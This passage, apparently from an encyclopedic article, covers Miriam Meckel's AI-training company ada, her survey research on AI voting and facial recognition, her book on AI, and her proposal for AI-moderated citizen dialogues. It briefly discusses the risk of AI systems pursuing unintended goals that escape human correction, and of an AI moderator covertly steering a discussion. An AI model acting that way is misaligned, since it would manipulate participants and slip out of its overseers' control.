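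Other income comes from conferences and from white papers on the use of AI in companies. The fifth edition of Morals & Machines took place in May 2023, with ada selling tickets for a day at the Deutsches Theater in Munich. The partners were the Bavarian ministry for digital affairs, the city of Munich and the Boston Consulting Group. Volkswagen's chief executive, Oliver Blume, was among the speakers, and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini was to receive a new prize for her work on bias in AI systems. Such events probably also help ada find clients, since they bring together the kind of companies that buy the fellowship. The contract terms treat orders as confidential, so ada's revenue cannot be calculated from its number of clients.

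The terms also allow both sides to use the results of joint projects for their own purposes free of charge. For ada, this includes later programmes with other clients, so work by one company's employees can become teaching material for another's.

ada's origins in journalism create a possible conflict of interest, because it publishes editorial content about an economy in which its clients are major companies. The terms promise that ada will not influence its own editorial team. But the same clause commits ada to consulting a client before any communication that mentions it. This may only refer to advertising and press releases. If it also covers articles, it is hard to reconcile with editorial independence, because a newsroom that has to consult the companies it writes about is not fully independent of them.

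### Management, ownership and activity in 2026

Meckel ran ada as chief executive in its early years and still held that post in March 2023, when the company had more than 30 staff. Steinacker was then the other senior manager, and Pausder had the looser role of ambassador. Meckel has since become executive chairwoman. The title suggests that she has passed on some of the daily management but still does more than a supervisory chair would. It doesn't show how much authority she has, because it has no fixed meaning in German company law, where the managing directors legally represent a GmbH.

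It is less clear who owns ada in 2026. The media group co-founded the company, but in more recent descriptions on its website, ada says only that the three women founded it "out of" the group, which would fit whether the group had kept its stake or sold it. German limited companies must file a list of their shareholders with the commercial register, and ada's list, under HRB 90708 in Düsseldorf, would be much better evidence than its marketing.

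In 2021 Meckel won the special prize of the Ernst Schneider Prize, a business journalism award given by German chambers of commerce and industry. In 2025 she received the Rudolf Diesel Medal, a German award for innovation. The other recipients that year were the AI researcher Wolfgang Wahlster, Fabian Wildfang and the automation entrepreneur Hans Beckhoff. Both awards recognise Meckel personally, so they are not evidence of how well ada's programmes work.

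ada was still in business in late 2026, under the name ada Academy for Transformation. It was offering the fellowship and a German-language newsletter, *Brief aus der Zukunft* ("Letter from the future"). The newsletter had been weekly in 2023 but now came out every other Sunday. ada Learning's *ada Newsletter* credits it to an "AI-based editor", also called Ada, which works within guidelines on content. Staff check and approve every issue, and Meckel and Steinacker contribute ideas.

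## Research and public argument about artificial intelligence

### A survey on letting AI vote

While Meckel was building ada, she and Léa Steinacker also worked on two survey studies of public opinion about governments' use of AI. Both studies came out in 2022, before ChatGPT was released that November, so hardly any respondents could have used generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request).

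In *AI Suffrage*, Suter, Meckel and colleagues asked people in Greece, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States to imagine that their government had introduced a new system in which an AI voted instead of citizens. The AI would collect digital data about all citizens to find out their opinions and political preferences. Policy proposals would be based on this information, and those that matched the majority view would become law. Respondents then rated their support for the system on a five-point scale.

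| Country | Respondents | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,705 | 39% | 34% |
| Switzerland | 1,094 | 37% | 37% |
| United States | 1,632 | 37% | 45% |
| Greece | 1,612 | 25% | 50% |

No country had a majority in favour, although Suter and colleagues count Singapore as supporting the idea. Still, more than a third of respondents in three countries said they would give up voting, which is a lot for such a drastic proposal. Actual support would probably be lower, because respondents risked nothing by agreeing to an imaginary system.

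The researchers found almost no support for their expectation that people who were unhappy with politics would be keener on the system. Confidence in the government and opinions of politicians' competence made no significant difference in any of the four countries. People who thought the system would produce better policies had 1.6 to 2 times the odds of supporting it. This is less informative than it sounds, because people who like a proposal will usually also say that it would work well. In three countries, people who felt unsure of their own political judgement were also slightly more willing to accept the system.

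These results weaken Suter and colleagues' suggestion that AI might restore trust in public institutions, because people who lacked that trust were no more interested in AI than anyone else. Meckel had already written about the idea in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung in June 2020, under a headline suggesting that algorithms might soon be in charge where politics fails.

A market research firm recruited respondents through links in apps and on mobile websites, and offered small rewards such as vouchers. It set quotas for age and gender, but people who answer surveys on their phones probably like technology more than the average citizen, which would bias the sample. The paper also describes a milder system, in which AI would only make recommendations and ordinary elections would continue. The survey did not cover this version, so it can't show whether opponents objected to AI in politics or only to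 losing their vote.

Another objection is one of principle and doesn't depend on how well the system predicts opinions. In *Roboter-Republik*, a column about politicians who let machines speak for them, Siepmann (2026) recalls a statement in a 1979 IBM manual that a computer can never be held accountable, and argues that people in a democracy should have human representatives. The argument applies even more strongly to automated voting, because voters can remove a politician who misjudges them, but if the system cast their votes, they would have no vote to remove it with.

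### Attitudes to facial recognition

In *Under big brother's watchful eye* (2023, published online in 2022), Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel studied public attitudes toward facial recognition software, which governments were already using to identify people by comparing images of their faces with stored ones. They combined an online survey in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States with longer interviews. Approval of government use in public places was highest in China and lowest in Germany and the United States. People were generally more willing to accept it if they trusted government institutions, wanted the central government to manage the technology, and liked technology in general. Privacy concerns had the largest influence in all four countries.

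*Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reported percentages for these countries. They surveyed 6,633 people in August and September 2019 and analysed the answers of the 6,099 who had heard of facial recognition. They asked whether respondents accepted or opposed it in general, and then about particular uses.

| Country | Respondents | Accept in general | Oppose in general | Accept private use | Accept government use |
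|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,628 | 67% | 9% | 71% | 51% |
| United Kingdom | 1,524 | 50% | 22% | 50% | 42% |
| United States | 1,409 | 48% | 25% | 52% | 37% |
| Germany | 1,538 | 38% | 31% | 33% | 38% |

The figures for government use fit the ranking in the later article. Only 15% of German and 17% of Chinese respondents accepted private companies running the technology, while more than half in both countries accepted partnerships between companies and the state.

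The later paper's emphasis on privacy seems to fit the findings of both papers better than the researchers' 2021 conclusion that people thought mainly of convenience and security rather than surveillance and control. Most respondents in the 2021 survey expected facial recognition to increase surveillance, and those who expected it to violate privacy were less accepting of it in every country.

The Chinese figures need particular care. Respondents were again recruited through apps and websites, and people in an authoritarian state may not want to tell survey researchers that they oppose government technology. In Biometric Update's *Study finds factors behind a society’s acceptance of biometric surveillance*, an account of the later study, Chinese interviewees express helplessness or resignation about the use of their data. One said the information had leaked long before facial recognition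 arrived. People who think resistance is pointless may say they accept the technology without approving of it.

Later research also found the difference between China and the West but suggests that it is mostly specific to AI. *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025), a study of traffic surveillance, found that Chinese participants accepted AI-powered systems more than Europeans and Americans did. Acceptance of conventional surveillance did not differ by region.

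### The argument of *Alles überall auf einmal*

Meckel and Steinacker turned to a general audience with *Alles überall auf einmal* ("Everything everywhere all at once"), which Rowohlt published in early 2024. They took the title from a film about parallel universes that they had watched on a flight to the SXSW festival. According to Rowohlt's *Alles überall auf einmal* (2025), the book had sold 30,000 copies by the time the paperback came out in June 2025 with a new foreword.

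In *Alles überall auf einmal*, Meckel and Steinacker argue that the release of ChatGPT was the "iPhone moment" of AI, when a technology for specialists became available to everyone. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology that will affect most of the economy and society, as electricity did. They maintain that it must always support people and make them better at what they do. They would have preferred a name such as "enriched intelligence" or "machine usefulness", because they see AI as a tool.

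Meckel and Steinacker hope AI will take over tedious recurring tasks and give people more free time. They also expect that it could raise productivity after decades of stagnation. In their chapter on the labour market, they discuss a 15-hour week and favour enriching jobs over replacing workers. NEXT Conference's *Will AI change everything everywhere all at once?* (2024), a review of the book, quotes a 2015 study that Meckel and Steinacker cite, which found that machines were no closer to making human labour unnecessary than at any time in 150 years. That is weak evidence about generative AI, because in 2015 no machine could write a usable report or computer program from a short request. Meckel and Steinacker expect the labour market to change radically.

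Meckel and Steinacker begin their discussion of knowledge with a 1931 science-fiction story in which a businessman hires 500 men to read 750,000 books, then has their brains removed and connected to a radio. The machine answers its first query with an empty political slogan. They see chatbots as a modern version of this library of brains. A chatbot gives quick access to a huge store of knowledge, but it works by calculating which word is likely to come next, and being able to define love, for example, doesn't mean that it understands love.

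Meckel and Steinacker illustrated the models' weakness at arithmetic by asking how long 9,600 people, each answering one question a minute, would need to answer 175 billion questions. ChatGPT's first answer was 0.0264 weeks. GPT-4 gave just under 35 years, which is correct if they work without breaks, and a later version allowed for working hours and gave about 152 years. Meckel and Steinacker concluded that language models could not really calculate unless the training data contained what they needed. That was a reasonable warning to beginners in 2023, but it is now out of date, as the improvement across the three answers already suggested it would be.

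Meckel and Steinacker think the greatest danger to public debate is a flood of machine-made content that leaves people unable to agree on what is true. One chapter deals with deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or sound) and another with the marketing of political messages. They also imagine an AI that sifts public discussion, including its emotions, and gives an accurate picture of society at any moment. They ask whether this would lead to better conversations or to a fight over the signals the AI evaluates. Such a fight is a serious problem for any system of this kind, because groups that know how it measures opinion have a reason to fake those signals.

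Other risks in the book include discrimination that looks like neutral statistics and the gradual loss of personal autonomy. The book also describes how building AI harms people, including Kenyan workers paid two dollars an hour to remove violent and racist material for OpenAI. Meckel and Steinacker recommend that people practise using AI, learn roughly how it works, and find out which tasks it suits. They argue that humans should remain central to the economy and make the important decisions about their own future.

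### Regulation and catastrophic risk

Meckel and Steinacker want AI to be regulated, and they think good rules would help innovation by giving companies a reliable framework. One chapter of their book compares the approaches of the European Union, the United States and China at the end of 2023, along with international efforts. According to NEXT Conference, the chapter ends with a plea to concentrate on immediate problems: data protection, discrimination, content moderation, liability and sustainability.

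They are much less worried about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. They do explain the fear that large language models are a step towards a general AI that outperforms people at everything, reprograms itself and pursues its own goals. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 to warn about it and called humanity a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. But NEXT Conference reports that they accept none of the "doom theories". According to the publisher's description at the front of the book, people need not fear being abolished, because everything AI does results from how people deal with it.

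This is a weak answer to Hinton. The fear is that developers will build systems whose goals they did not intend and can't correct, and those systems would still be human products. Meckel and Steinacker do address this "alignment problem" in a section of the book, and the last chapter discusses how the world limited the spread of nuclear weapons. But they also ask what being human will mean once AI surpasses people cognitively, and it is not obvious that something cleverer than its users will remain their tool. In Meckel's *NEXT*, people lose control partly because they keep thinking of algorithms as tools.

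### Reviews and a commercial interest

NEXT Conference recommended the book to readers who need an overview, and praised its broad perspective and long list of sources. Trippel, in *ALLES ÜBERALL AUF EINMAL*, called it easy to read and entertaining, and welcomed its focus on opportunities as a change from "typical German angst". Trippel also quoted the weekly Die Zeit, which called it an excellent introduction. Both reviews are short recommendations and do not test the book's forecasts.

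Others who study the same questions have been more pessimistic than Meckel. Ballweber (2026), in *Die Besonderheiten der Technik*, reviews a book by the philosopher Dorothea Winter, who thinks AI affects democracy mainly for the worse and considers capitalism the decisive cause. Ballweber finds important weaknesses in Winter's analysis but still thinks readers can learn a lot from it. Spielkamp's *KI und Demokratie* (2026) is not about Meckel, but it conflicts more directly with her optimism. Spielkamp argues that AI influences its users, and therefore democracy, even when they use it for everyday purposes. If so, teaching people to use AI well would not be enough, because the influence doesn't depend on misuse.

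Meckel also has a financial interest in the subject. The book advises people to learn about AI, and its two authors co-founded ada, which sells AI training. Premium Speakers advertises her lectures on the book in almost the same words as the publisher's description, including the assurance that people need not fear being abolished. This does not make the advice wrong, and she had written about technology for many years before she co-founded ada.

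### AI in citizen dialogues

In 2026 Meckel returned to the use of AI in democracy with a much more modest proposal than automated voting. *Thomas Mann Fellows 2026*, an announcement by Villa Aurora & Thomas Mann House, lists her among eight people chosen for residencies in Los Angeles under the theme "In Search of a Common Cause". During the fellowship, she wants to work with people from technology and science to lay the foundations for citizen dialogues, in which members of the public discuss a political question and report their views. AI would moderate and analyse these dialogues.

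In a dialogue, people state their own views, hear other people's, and may change their minds, whereas the software in *AI Suffrage* would have inferred what people wanted from their data and then voted for them. The AI would help run the discussion and make sense of the results, while elected politicians could still make the decision. This is close to the milder system that the 2022 survey did not test, and Siepmann's objection about accountability applies much less to it.

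In a 25-minute radio interview with Vladimir Balzer on 15 November 2026, Meckel said that people already use AI for manipulation, but that it could also help bind citizens more closely to democracy (Deutschlandfunk, *KI als Chance für eine bessere und transparentere Demokratie*, 2026). According to the broadcaster's headline, she thinks AI could make democracy more accessible, direct and pragmatic.

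The law professor Stephan Breidenbach shares some of this optimism. In Mehr Demokratie's December 2026 interview *Ein Staat, der sich kümmert…*, he sees real opportunities in AI for participation and democracy. Mehr Demokratie campaigns for more direct democracy, so it has its own reasons to welcome new forms of participation.

The part of Meckel's claim about access has firmer support. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, an August 2026 study from Bertelsmann Stiftung, concludes that AI can make participation more accessible and efficient and extend it to more people. This is plausible because a human moderator can lead only a small group, and officials need a long time to read thousands of comments. Software can hold many conversations at once, translate them and sort contributions by subject.

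The Bertelsmann Stiftung also identifies risks and recommends ways to use AI responsibly. Some dangers are clear from how such a dialogue would work. An AI that summarises thousands of contributions has to leave most of them out, and unusual opinions are the easiest to lose. An AI moderator could also steer a discussion through its questions without participants noticing. An organised group could submit large numbers of machine-written comments, which would be the fight over signals that Meckel and Steinacker described in 2024.

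It is also unclear whether the people who most need to be won back would take part. In 2024 IE University in Spain surveyed more than 3,000 people in ten European countries. Davies (2024) reports that 67% feared hackers could alter election results and over 30% believed AI had already influenced how they voted. Most respondents nevertheless trusted AI when the police and military used it for surveillance, so their distrust was partly specific to elections. Younger people seem more open. TRT World reported that about 34% of Europeans aged 18 to 34 would trust an AI app to vote for them. *AI Suffrage* had found no effect of age, though in different countries and with a different question. If AI dialogues attract mainly the young and people who like technology, they could give a distorted picture of public opinion even if they are very accessible.

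Meckel's larger claim, that AI could bind people more closely to democracy, needs a different kind of evidence. Making participation easier doesn't necessarily make people more attached to democracy, and someone who spends an evening in a discussion that the government then ignores may trust the government less. A good test would randomly assign people to a dialogue with an AI moderator, one with a human moderator, or no dialogue, and measure their trust in democratic institutions beforehand and again some months later.
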